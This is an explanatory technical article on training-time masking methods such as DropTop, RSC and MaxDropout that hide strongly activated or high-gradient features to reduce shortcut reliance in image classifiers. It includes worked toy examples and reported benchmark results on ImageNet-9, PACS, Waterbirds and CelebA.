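# Masking the strongest activations during training to reduce shortcut reliance in image classifiers

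## What is a shortcut in an image classifier, and why hide the features a network responds to most?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels, but it doesn't specify which properties of the picture the network should use to make its predictions. Suppose most cows in the training set stand on green fields and most camels on sand. A network can then get most labels right from the colour of the ground, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. The colour of the ground is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's build is a core feature, which belongs to the object itself and keeps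 predicting the label when the setting changes.

One family of remedies, developed mostly between 2016 and 2023, finds the features to which the network responds most strongly during training, hides them, and has the network predict the label from what is left. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand, since annotating every patch of grass in a large dataset is impractical. The justification rests on a few claims about how networks learn. Most of these claims have good support, but the claim that easily learned features produce the strongest responses is less well supported, and the justification depends heavily on it.

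### Positions, channels and tokens

Convolutional networks process an image in layers. Each layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid of positions covering the image, with many numbers at each position. Each of those numbers belongs to a different channel, which is the output of one learned filter applied across the whole grid. One channel might have high values at vertical edges, and another at fur. ResNet-18, a small and widely used convolutional network, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a final feature map of 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels. Its early layers have finer grids and respond to edges and colours, while its late layers have coarser grids and respond to features closer to object parts, such as heads and wheels.

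A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then pass information between tokens. Masking works in much the same way here, with each token treated as a position and the entries in its list as channels.

Averaging a feature map over its channels gives an activation map, which has one number per position and is highest where the network responds most strongly. Some papers call this an attention map, but it is different from self-attention, which transformers use to exchange information between tokens. The simplest methods mask the few per cent of positions with the highest values.

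Two common kinds of shortcut are background cues, which lie outside the object, and local cues, which lie in a small part of the object or in its fine texture. *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells dogs from birds. It may be able to identify birds from the sky alone and dogs from their legs alone.

Kim and colleagues built their method, DropTop, for online continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks from images it receives only once, with a small memory of stored examples. Each task adds new classes, which can make shortcuts more harmful. For example, a network can recognise dogs by their legs until the next task adds other animals with legs. The feature is then a poor starting point for learning the new classes, and old predictions that depended on it go wrong. To measure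 the harm, Kim and colleagues trained one network on pictures containing only backgrounds and another on pictures containing only the objects. With all classes available at once, accuracy was 28.4% for backgrounds and 29.1% for objects. With the classes split into four successive tasks, the averages were 31.9% and 34.4%, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

### How an easy cue comes to dominate

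Networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme this bias can be. In one of their synthetic datasets, every coordinate of the input predicts the label perfectly, but one coordinate separates the two classes with a single threshold, while in the others the classes alternate in five bands. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of chosen coordinates across examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. They repeated the test on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks used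 the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The most useful result for masking comes from an experiment in which Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate from the data. The same kinds of network, trained on the same number of examples, then learned the complex coordinates to 100% accuracy, so neither the architecture nor the amount of data had been the obstacle. The experimenters knew which coordinate to remove, however, while a masking method has to estimate which features to hide.

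"Simple" here means that the decision boundary has few straight pieces, a definition that is hard to apply to a photograph. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a looser notion called availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how reliably that feature predicts the label. Size makes a feature more available. When they generated images with a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the class less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects do, which may be part of why networks so often learn them.

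After a network learns an easy cue, it can fail to learn the others. The usual explanation is gradient starvation, a name that goes back to *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each weight update, is a sum of contributions from the training examples. With the standard cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution shrinks as its prediction becomes confident and correct. Once the network can classify the bird pictures by the sky, those pictures barely change the weights, and the network does not learn the shape of the bird. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that, for two coupled features in a linearised network, making the stronger feature even stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The same paper discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every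 diagram. A network trained on the book learns to find the arrow. This is harmless in itself, but it brings the loss close to zero, which leaves no pressure to learn chess.

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large output scores, meant to decouple features so that strong ones no longer hold back weak ones. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs classified there by hair colour, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by about three points. This result required four separately tuned settings, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

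Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that networks learn shortcuts first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) isolated the core and spurious parts of images by hand and found that the output scores driven by the spurious part converged much faster. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove for linear networks that features shared by the largest clusters of training images are learned faster and also weigh more in the output after training has converged. Longer training alone may therefore not fix the problem.

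If this is right, hiding the easy cue should help, because the loss goes back up, the gradient returns, and only the remaining features can bring the loss down again. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument. It hides the first features a network learns, whether or not they are spurious, on the grounds that a network with a wider set of features performs better when some are missing. DropTop relies on a stronger premise, that shortcut features have higher activations than other features. Kim and colleagues infer this from work on simplicity bias and gradient starvation, but that work is about which features determine the output. Whether those features also have larger activations is a separate empirical question.

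### A classifier with two features

A linear classifier with two inputs per image illustrates both the promise and the risk of masking. The inputs are a background feature of size 3 and a shape feature of size 1, and in training both always have the same sign as the correct class, plus or minus. If b and s are the weights on background and shape, the margin is m = 3b + s, which is positive when the prediction is right. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), each step of gradient descent adds 3ηq to b and ηq to s, where η is the learning rate and q = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class.

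Both weights start at zero and every step changes them in the ratio 3:1, so they stay in that ratio. Each feature contributes its weight times its size to the score. The background and shape contributions are therefore in the ratio 3 × 3 to 1 × 1, and the background supplies nine tenths of the score. Suppose training stops at a margin of 5, with b = 1.5 and s = 0.5. By then q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the shape weight is growing about 75 times more slowly than at the start, a small example of gradient starvation.

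If a mask hides the background throughout training, the background's weight stays at zero, and the shape weight reaches about 2.6 instead of 0.5 in the same training time (assuming small steps). At test time the mask is off and both features are visible, but the background doesn't affect the score.

If the shape instead has size 3 and the background size 1, the rule "hide the largest feature" hides the shape. The table gives the score for the correct class in each case, first with the usual background and then with the opposite one. A negative score means the classifier is wrong.

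| Feature sizes | Training | Weights (b, s) | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 3, shape 1 | Ordinary | 1.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| Background 3, shape 1 | Largest feature hidden | 0, 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Background 1, shape 3 | Ordinary | 0.5, 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Background 1, shape 3 | Largest feature hidden | 2.6, 0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |

In the last two rows, masking makes an already robust classifier fail. This happens because the rule selects activations only by their size, regardless of whether they represent background or shape.

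The example leaves out the exceptions found in real training sets, such as the occasional waterbird over land. Suppose the size-3 background has the wrong sign in one image out of twenty. In the long run b settles near 0.5 while s keeps growing, because only the shape is right for every image, and the model eventually classifies the exceptions correctly too. So with two features and enough training, the shape outweighs the shortcut. This often fails in practice, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give one explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their linear classifier had a perfectly reliable feature, a shortcut ten times larger that was right 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of pure noise. Trained on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut usually pointed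 the wrong way. It had used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Photographs also contain plenty of incidental detail that a classifier can memorise.

The share of exceptions seems to matter a great deal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network on a task where the true signal depends on two inputs jointly and the shortcut is a single input. When exceptions are vanishingly rare, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to have learned the signal if the shortcut were absent. When their share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the signal, though it does not forget the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which exceptions supply a growing share of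 the gradient once a shortcut has saturated. In capable models this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias, in which case ordinary training does what masking is supposed to do.

Ordinary dropout, a standard regulariser, also sets features to zero during training, but it chooses them at random. It would help somewhat in the two-feature example, since the background would vanish on some steps. But in an image, the sky may fill hundreds of positions, and dropping a random 5% of them leaves 95% of the sky. Shah and colleagues found that dropout at rates of 5% and 10% had a negligible effect on simplicity bias, and it did not help in the two-dimensional task of *Gradient Starvation* either. Any masking experiment therefore needs a control that drops the same share of features at random. Without it, a gain from targeting the strongest features can't be distinguished from a gain from regularisation.

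Simplicity bias can also be useful. If the dominant feature still predicts the label in the test data, starvation protects the network from overfitting to weaker features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, find that more data rules out trivial shortcuts in some regimes, while in others less data keeps a network from learning complex, unreliable cues. Training may also have to keep discouraging a shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs and trained networks while the texture was uninformative about the label. Accuracy on images whose texture pointed to the wrong class was 30.5%, but it fell to 4.7% after one pass through data in which texture did predict the label.

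### The test sets

Testing for shortcuts requires images in which the shortcut is missing or misleading. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which groups part of the large ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. One version, Only-FG, shows the object on a black background. Two others paste the object onto a background from another image, which is from the same class in Mixed-Same and from a random class in Mixed-Rand. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. *Noise or Signal* reports gaps of 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. DropTop's tests use eight of the nine classes, split into four tasks of two classes each.

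Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which scrambles the local texture but leaves the outlines mostly intact. A classifier that depends on fur or skin patterns does badly on it.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land, but in the test set only half do. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the model does worst.

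In the CelebA hair colour task, the classifier predicts whether the person in a portrait is blond. Most blond people in the set are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%) show blond men. The figures of 40.4% and 83.2% given earlier are for blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average, which hides the lower accuracy on this group.

PACS differs in that nobody planted or identified a particular shortcut in it. It contains seven classes of object in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). In the standard test, researchers train a network on three styles and measure its accuracy on the fourth.

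## How is a mask built from activations?

A feature map holds tens of thousands of numbers, and there are several ways to choose its strongest features. A method can rank individual numbers, or it can rank positions and treat all the channels at a position as one unit. It can then remove a fixed percentage of the features, or everything above some fraction of the highest value. The result is a drop mask, an array with zeros for the chosen features and ones everywhere else. Multiplying the feature map by this mask during training erases the chosen features and leaves the rest unchanged.

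Kim and colleagues built DropTop's mask to counter shortcuts, but its components come from methods with other purposes. Most of these methods were regularisers, and one was meant to help networks locate whole objects.

### Earlier masks

Ordinary dropout has little effect in convolutional layers. Neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, so deleting numbers at random hardly reduces the network's dependence on any of them, as Li, Ma and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Dropout Methods and Experimental Verification in Recommendation* (2022). In 2016 Sungheon Park and Nojun Kwak proposed Max-drop, a regulariser that removes high values instead. Their code, published as *Source codes for 'Analysis on the Dropout Effect in Convolutional Neural Networks'*, has two modes. One finds the highest number within each channel, and the other finds the highest number across all channels at each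 position. By default, the layer sets each of these maxima to zero with a probability of 10%. An optional window also clears the surrounding positions. Without the window, the first mode erases on average about 6 of the 65,536 numbers in a map of 32 by 32 positions with 64 channels, and the second erases about 102.

Choe and Shim (2019), in *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, instead wanted to draw a box around an object using a network trained only on class labels. Such a network tends to respond to the most distinctive part of the object, such as a bird's head, so the box is too small. Hiding that part during training makes the network learn the rest of the object.

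Their layer compares positions in the activation map rather than individual activations, and erases every position whose value exceeds a fixed share of the map's maximum. For convolutional networks, they recommend a share of 80% for VGG and InceptionV3, 90% for ResNet and 95% for MobileNet. The layer therefore hides very few positions when the map has a single sharp peak, but can hide most of them when the map is nearly flat. It applies the mask in 75% of training steps and never at test time. In the remaining training steps, it uses a map that emphasises the same region instead.

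When the mask was applied at every step, the network never received the most informative part of the image, and its accuracy on 200 bird species was 57.4%, compared with 62.3% at the recommended rate. In the best configuration, the share of birds that the network both named and located correctly rose from 34.4% to 52.4%, while classification accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.3%. Choe and Shim accepted that loss because they cared about the accuracy of the bounding boxes.

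*MaxDropout* (Santos, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) returned to masking single numbers for regularisation. It normalises a layer's output, finds the highest value and erases every number above (1 − rate) times that value. At each step it draws the rate at random between zero and a chosen limit. The rate sets this threshold, not the share of numbers removed. At a rate of 0.3, MaxDropout erases every number above 70% of the maximum, which may be a handful of numbers or thousands.

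On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, MaxDropout lowered the error of a ResNet-18 from 24.5% to 21.9%. Much of that gain depends on the choice of baseline, since *MaxDropoutV2* (Santos, Roder and colleagues, 2022) lists the same kind of network at 22.5% without MaxDropout. In a Wide ResNet, replacing ordinary dropout, which drops activations at random, with MaxDropout changed the error from 18.85% to 18.81%, so targeting the strongest activations gained almost nothing. But CIFAR's test images resemble its training images, so this result doesn't show whether targeting helps when the shortcut is missing from the test images.

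MaxDropoutV2 sums the feature map over channels, ranks the resulting positions, and applies one mask to every channel. On a 32 by 32 by 64 map, this reduces comparisons from 65,536 to 1,024. Training ran about 10% faster, with nearly the same error. Summing over channels ranks positions in the same order as averaging, which Choe and Shim had already used to build an activation map for localisation.

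| Method | What it ranks | What it removes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-drop (2016) | Single numbers, within a channel or across channels at one position | Each maximum, with 10% probability | Regularisation |
| Attention-based Dropout Layer (2019) | Positions, averaged over channels | Positions above 80–95% of the maximum | Object localisation |
| MaxDropout (2020) | Single numbers in a layer | Numbers above (1 − rate) × maximum | Regularisation |
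| MaxDropoutV2 (2022) | Positions, summed over channels | Positions above a threshold | Regularisation |
| DropTop (2023) | Positions, from two layers combined | The top κ% | Less reliance on shortcuts |

### DropTop's mask

DropTop also ranks positions, but it combines two layers to do so and removes a percentage of them. Kim and colleagues take the feature maps of the first and last layers, F_first and F_last. They enlarge the last map to the height and width of the first, multiply the two maps element by element, and average the product over channels. This gives a fused activation map A:

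A = average over channels of (F_first × enlarged F_last)

The mask M has one entry for each position (i, j):

M(i, j) = 0 if A(i, j) is among the highest κ% of values in A, and 1 otherwise

The percentage κ is the drop intensity, which DropTop sets separately for each class and adjusts during training. The network then multiplies every channel of the first feature map by M, so all later layers use the masked version. Masking the first layer matters because a feature erased only near the output could still have affected the outputs of all earlier layers.

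There is no mask at test time. Ordinary dropout rescales the values so that a layer's expected output is the same in training and testing. DropTop's formula does not include this rescaling, though this probably matters little when the mask hides only a few per cent of positions.

Multiplying the two maps element by element requires them to have the same number of channels, but in a ResNet-18 the first map usually has 64 and the last has 512. Kim and colleagues describe how they match height and width, but not channels. A simple solution would be to average the last map over its channels and multiply each channel of the first map by the result. The following example uses this version, in which the fused map is the product of two ordinary activation maps.

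### The steps on a small grid

Suppose a picture shows a bird against the sky. The first feature map has 4 by 4 positions and two channels, one for colour and one for edges. Sky fills the upper half, except for the bird's head at row 2, column 4, and a dark wing tip at row 2, column 2. The body is in the lower right. Each cell gives the colour value, then the edge value. All the numbers are invented.

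| First layer | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 0 | 7, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Row 2 | 5, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 10 |
| Row 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 6, 12 | 4, 10 |
| Row 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 8 | 3, 9 |

The last layer is coarser, with 2 by 2 positions. Averaged over channels, its values are 8 in the upper left, 2 in the upper right, 1 in the lower left and 3 in the lower right, so it responds most strongly to the patch of sky on the left. Enlarging the map copies each value into a block of four positions. At row 1, column 2, the products are 7 × 8 = 56 and 1 × 8 = 8, and their average is 32. Repeating this calculation at every position gives the fused map.

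| Fused map | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 24 (hidden) | 32 (hidden) | 6 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 24 (hidden) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 (hidden) | 21 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 |

With κ at 25%, the mask hides the four most strongly activated of the 16 positions. In the first feature map, the pair 7, 1 at row 1, column 2 becomes 0, 0, as do the pairs at the other three hidden positions. The remaining 12 are unchanged. Three of the hidden positions are sky and one is part of the bird, so even in this favourable case the mask removes some of what the network should learn.

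Neither layer alone would have produced this mask. The last layer has the value 8 across the whole upper-left block, so a mask based on it would hide the wing tip along with the sky. The first layer's averages are highest at the bird's edges (9, 7, 6 and 6), so a mask based on them would hide four positions on the bird and no sky.

The number of positions hidden in the grid also depends on the cutting rule. A threshold at 90% of the maximum, which Choe and Shim use for ResNet, would be 28.8 and hide one position. A threshold at 50% would hide six. DropTop hides a fixed percentage of positions, so it would always hide four in this grid, however peaked or flat the map is.

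### Real sizes and cost

For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the first feature map of a ResNet-18 usually has 32 by 32 positions, or 1,024. Kim and colleagues hide 5% of them, about 51. They also tested DropTop on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, where they hide 2% of the 196 tokens, about 4. When κ is lower than these percentages, DropTop hides randomly chosen positions to make up the difference. In the transformer experiments, κ started at 1%, so about two of the four hidden tokens were the strongest and the other two were random.

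Masks of this size leave most of a large background in place. If sky covers half of a 32 by 32 map and all 51 zeros fall on it, they remove only a tenth of the sky. DropTop computes a new mask at every step, so the hidden part can change, but the network never has to classify a bird with all of the sky hidden.

The fusion adds computing time because the ranking depends on the last layer while the mask acts on the first. Each batch has to go through the network once to produce the mask and again to train on the masked features. Kim and colleagues put the extra computation at four thirds of a forward pass per training step, including the periodic checks for adjusting κ. Choe and Shim avoid the second pass by masking each layer with its own activation map, which adds almost no computation.

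Kim and colleagues measured the overhead for experience replay, a basic continual-learning method that mixes stored images into each new batch. On the ImageNet-9 tasks, training time rose about 16%, from 42.55 to 49.26 minutes. (They give 13.62%, which is the difference divided by the longer time.) Memory use rose about 1%, from 4.509 to 4.563 gigabytes.

### Why combine the first and last layers?

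The last layer is closest to the decision, so its responses are the most closely related to the class, but its map is coarse. In a ResNet-18 for 32-by-32-pixel images, this map usually has only 4 by 4 positions, each corresponding to 64 positions in the first map. If enlarging the map just copies its values, a 51-position mask based on the last layer alone falls within one of these 64-position blocks, regardless of where the boundary between bird and sky lies.

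The first layer has the opposite weakness, because its detailed responses are not specific to a class. When Choe and Shim added masks to more and more layers of a VGG network, masks in the late and middle layers gave the 52.4% localisation accuracy mentioned above, but adding masks at the two earliest pooling layers brought it back below 50%. They attribute the drop to early layers containing general features unrelated to the target class, so a mask computed there often misses the part of the image that distinguishes the class.

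Kim and colleagues tested how much fusion helps by removing it, so that the mask depended only on the last layer. They averaged accuracy over five continual-learning methods, first on ordinary test sets and then on ImageNet-9 images without backgrounds or with scrambled textures.

| How the mask chooses positions | Ordinary test sets | Cue-removed test sets |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers fused | 41.7% | 36.4% |
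| Last layer only | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| At random | 39.9% | 33.6% |

Without fusion, hiding the strongest last-layer positions was no better on average than hiding random ones. On the cue-removed images, the last-layer mask beat random dropping by 0.3 to 1.3 points for four of the five methods, but fell 2.9 points behind it for experience replay. The last layer may therefore carry a weak signal about where shortcuts are, and fusion appears to make that signal usable. The ablation did not test the first layer alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from combining layers and how much from the finer grid.

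*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) gives some indirect support for including an early layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four architectures into six blocks each and trained pairs of networks side by side. One network learned from clean images. In the other, some blocks learned from images with an added shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that matched the class, and the remaining blocks were shared with the first network. By varying which blocks learned from the shortcut images, they could estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors on clean test images.

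Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single block accounted for the whole effect. Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, while late blocks mostly lost core features. This is evidence against using only the last layer to build the mask. But they did not test masks, and the damage need not arise where activations are highest. They also found that dataset and architecture explained 87% of the variance in where fine-tuned networks encoded shortcuts, so combining the first and last layers may work well for one network and poorly for another.

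### What a high activation means

The fused map can locate strong responses more precisely, but it doesn't show whether they belong to a shortcut. Kim and colleagues define a shortcut feature, such as an animal's legs, as one with a high average activation on the classes in the training data and a substantial one on classes the network has not yet seen. A non-shortcut feature also has a high activation on the training classes, but a low one on unseen classes. Both are strong during training, when the unseen classes that would distinguish them are not available, so DropTop has to assume that shortcut features have the higher activations.

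Choe and Shim used almost the same operation but assumed the opposite, that the strongest region is the most informative part of the object. Their failures show that when this assumption holds, masking can teach the network a background cue, much as hiding the shape did in the classifier with two features. On ImageNet, an ordinary network located snowmobiles by responding to the vehicle. The network trained with masks also responded to the snow and trees, which were the next best evidence once the snowmobile was hidden. The problem hardly arose with the bird species, which share similar backgrounds of sky and trees, or with ImageNet's dog breeds, because the background doesn't help to distinguish those classes.

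"Strongest" is harder to interpret in transformers. The first and last layers of a ViT-B/16 have the same grid and the same number of channels, so DropTop's formula applies without any enlarging or matching. But tokens can contain negative numbers, and averaging the product of two tokens over their channels gives their dot product, up to a constant factor. The fused value is therefore highest where a patch's final token is large and still points in a similar direction to its initial one. If the network has completely transformed a patch's token, that patch could get a low value even if it matters a lot for the prediction.

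*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes a related difficulty in a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The paper scored patches by their relation to the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the prediction. Most of the highest-scoring patches showed background. Removing up to 70% of all patches from the input, starting with the highest-scoring, did not hurt accuracy, but removing the same share starting with the lowest-scoring reduced it sharply. The paper proposes that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training. A last-layer token can then respond strongly to a bird even if the patch at its position shows only sky.

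This score differs from DropTop's fused map, and the test masked a network that had already finished training. Still, the result suggests that masking could fail in transformers without an obvious sign. If the mask hides background patches that barely affect the network's predictions, the loss hardly rises, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything new.

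## Is it better to choose features by gradient, or to drop whole channels?

A feature can have a high activation and still have little effect on the prediction. Its gradient measures that effect more directly, as the change in the class score when the feature changes slightly. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which ranks features by gradient and hides the ones with the highest gradients. RSC is meant for domain generalisation, in which a network trains on some kinds of image and must classify another kind, as in the PACS benchmark.

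RSC ranks features by the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the feature map, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For a ResNet, one training step works as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature map, which has 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels.
2. Compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every number in that map. The result has the same shape as the map.
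3. Average the gradients over channels to get one value for each of the 49 positions, or over positions to get one value for each of the 512 channels.
4. Set the top p% of positions or channels to zero in the feature map.
5. Pass the masked map through the remaining layers, compute the loss, and update the whole network, including the layers before the mask.

In the main experiments, p is 33.3%, so a mask hides about 16 positions or 170 channels. RSC masks only a third of the images in each batch and chooses between positions and channels with equal probability. It uses no mask at test time.

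RSC takes less compute than DropTop because it ranks and masks features near the end of the network, so only the last layers have to run twice.

### Activation against gradient

A large activation means that a feature is present in the image, while a large gradient means that the class score is sensitive to the feature, whether or not it is present. A ResNet, for example, computes the score from its last feature map by averaging each channel over all positions, multiplying each average by a weight for the class, and adding up the results. The gradient of the score with respect to a channel's average is therefore just the weight.

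Suppose the last map had only four channels, with these invented values for a photograph of a bird facing away from the camera.

| Channel | Average activation | Gradient of the bird score | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sky colour | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Wing shape | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Beak | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The total score is 7.7. Masking the channel with the highest activation removes the edges and lowers the score only to 6.9. Masking the channel with the highest gradient removes the beak, which isn't visible, so the score stays at 7.7. The prediction depends most on the sky, and masking that channel would lower the score to 3.2. To find the sky channel, a method has to multiply activation by gradient.

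In such a network, the gradient also ranks the channels in the same order for every bird picture until the weights change. The mask will also hide the beak channel in pictures where the beak is visible, which does make those pictures harder to classify. So masking channels by gradient mainly stops a class from depending on a few heavily weighted channels, and adapts little to the individual picture.

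Gradient ranking would also have a milder effect than activation ranking on the two-feature classifier described earlier. The gradient of the score with respect to each feature is again that feature's weight, so hiding the feature with the larger gradient at every step lets the other catch up and keeps the two weights about equal. Suppose training stops when the margin on complete images reaches 5. With a background of size 3 and a shape of size 1, both weights are 1.25, and the score with the opposite background is −2.5. That is better than the −4.0 of ordinary training but worse than the 2.6 from always hiding the largest feature. With the sizes reversed, the score is 2.5, so the image is still classified correctly, whereas always hiding the largest feature gave −2.6.

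### The comparison on PACS

Huang and colleagues compared the selection rules on PACS with a ResNet-18. Their activation rule ranks features by norm, a measure of the overall size of their values. The table gives percentage accuracy for each test style, averaged over five runs. All three kinds of mask combine spatial and channel masking.

| What the mask hides | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Photo | Average |
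|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.96 | 73.93 | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| Random features | 79.55 | 75.56 | 74.39 | 95.36 | 81.22 |
| Highest activations | 81.03 | 77.86 | 76.65 | 96.11 | 82.91 |
| Highest gradients | 83.43 | 80.31 | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |

RSC raises accuracy by 5.2 points in total. Random masks account for 1.3 of them, choosing by activation adds 1.7, and choosing by gradient adds another 2.2. About half of the total comes from sketches, where accuracy rises by more than ten points. Huang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only style without colour, so a network may have to recognise the object itself to do well on them. On photographs, RSC does slightly worse than no masking.

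Another control in the same ablation was DropBlock, a form of dropout that erases random square blocks of neighbouring positions. It reached 82.46%, less than half a point below the activation rule. Much of the benefit of hiding the strongest activations might therefore come from hiding connected regions, wherever they are, so the case for ranking by activation looks weaker. The gradient rule's 2.7-point lead over DropBlock is harder to explain by the hiding of connected regions alone.

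A second team also found that selecting features by gradient works better than selecting them at random. In *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) ran RSC from its official code and got 81.73% with random masks and 83.90% with gradient masks. This gap of 2.2 points is smaller than the 3.9 points in the original ablation. Gradient selection also beat random selection by roughly 2.6 to 4 points in ordinary dropout, in DropBlock, and in SpatialDropout, which removes whole channels.

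Michalkiewicz and colleagues didn't test activations, so the evidence that gradients beat activations comes only from the original ablation by Huang and colleagues. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also list the random DropBlock control at 79.2%, more than three points below Huang's figure. This gap is larger than the 2.2-point lead of gradients over activations, so that lead needs to be replicated with both rules run under the same conditions.

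The gradient alone may also not be the best signal. Michalkiewicz and colleagues propose the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared mean of a parameter's gradient by its variance across the batch. A parameter ranks high if its gradient is consistent from image to image, not just large on average. With this ranking, RSC's accuracy rose from 83.90% to 84.38%, a small gain compared with that from replacing random masks with gradient masks.

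### Positions or channels?

Spatial masking hides everything the last feature map contains at a position. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 positions corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which might cover a bird's head or a piece of sky. Spatial masking therefore suits cues that occupy separate places, such as a background beside the object or one distinctive body part. It can't separate two cues in the same place, so hiding a leopard's spots also hides the part of the body they cover. Like DropTop's mask, it also leaves most of the background unmasked when the background fills the picture.

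Channel masking removes one kind of pattern everywhere in the image while keeping other patterns in the same places. Huang and colleagues compare the 512 channels to the red, green and blue of an ordinary image, except that they describe 512 characteristics of each position instead of three colours. If one channel responds to spots and another to the outline of a leg, a mask can hide the spots and keep the leg. It can also remove the blue of a sky that covers half the picture. Channel masking therefore suits textures, colours and drawing styles, provided that the network represents the cue in only a few channels. Often a cue is spread over many channels, or one channel responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes the mask less precise.

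On PACS, spatial masking alone reached 84.17% accuracy, and mixing in channel masks with the same percentages raised this to 85.15%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points on art, cartoons and sketches, but didn't change on photographs. That would fit a benefit from hiding style, because brushwork and colour occur all over an image. But Huang and colleagues don't report channel masking alone, so the gain could also come from using more varied masks.

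Experiments by Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the ranking method matters more than the unit dropped. When they ranked by gradient, dropping single activations gave 83.01%, blocks of positions 83.15%, and channels 83.22%. When they ranked by signal-to-noise ratio, blocks gave 84.43% and channels 83.31%. These results give little reason to prefer channels over positions in general.

A channel mask can use information other than the class score. In *DomainDrop*, Guo, Qi and Shi (2023) measured how much each channel's average activation varied between the styles in PACS. In the last block of an ordinary ResNet-18, many channels varied a lot, which suggests that they respond to style. DropTop and RSC cannot pick these channels out, because they never use the style of a training image. DomainDrop trains a small extra classifier to predict the style from the feature map. It then multiplies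 each channel's average activation by that classifier's weight for the channel and the correct style, and channels with a high product have a higher chance of being dropped. This is the product of activation and gradient from the bird example, applied to the style instead of the class.

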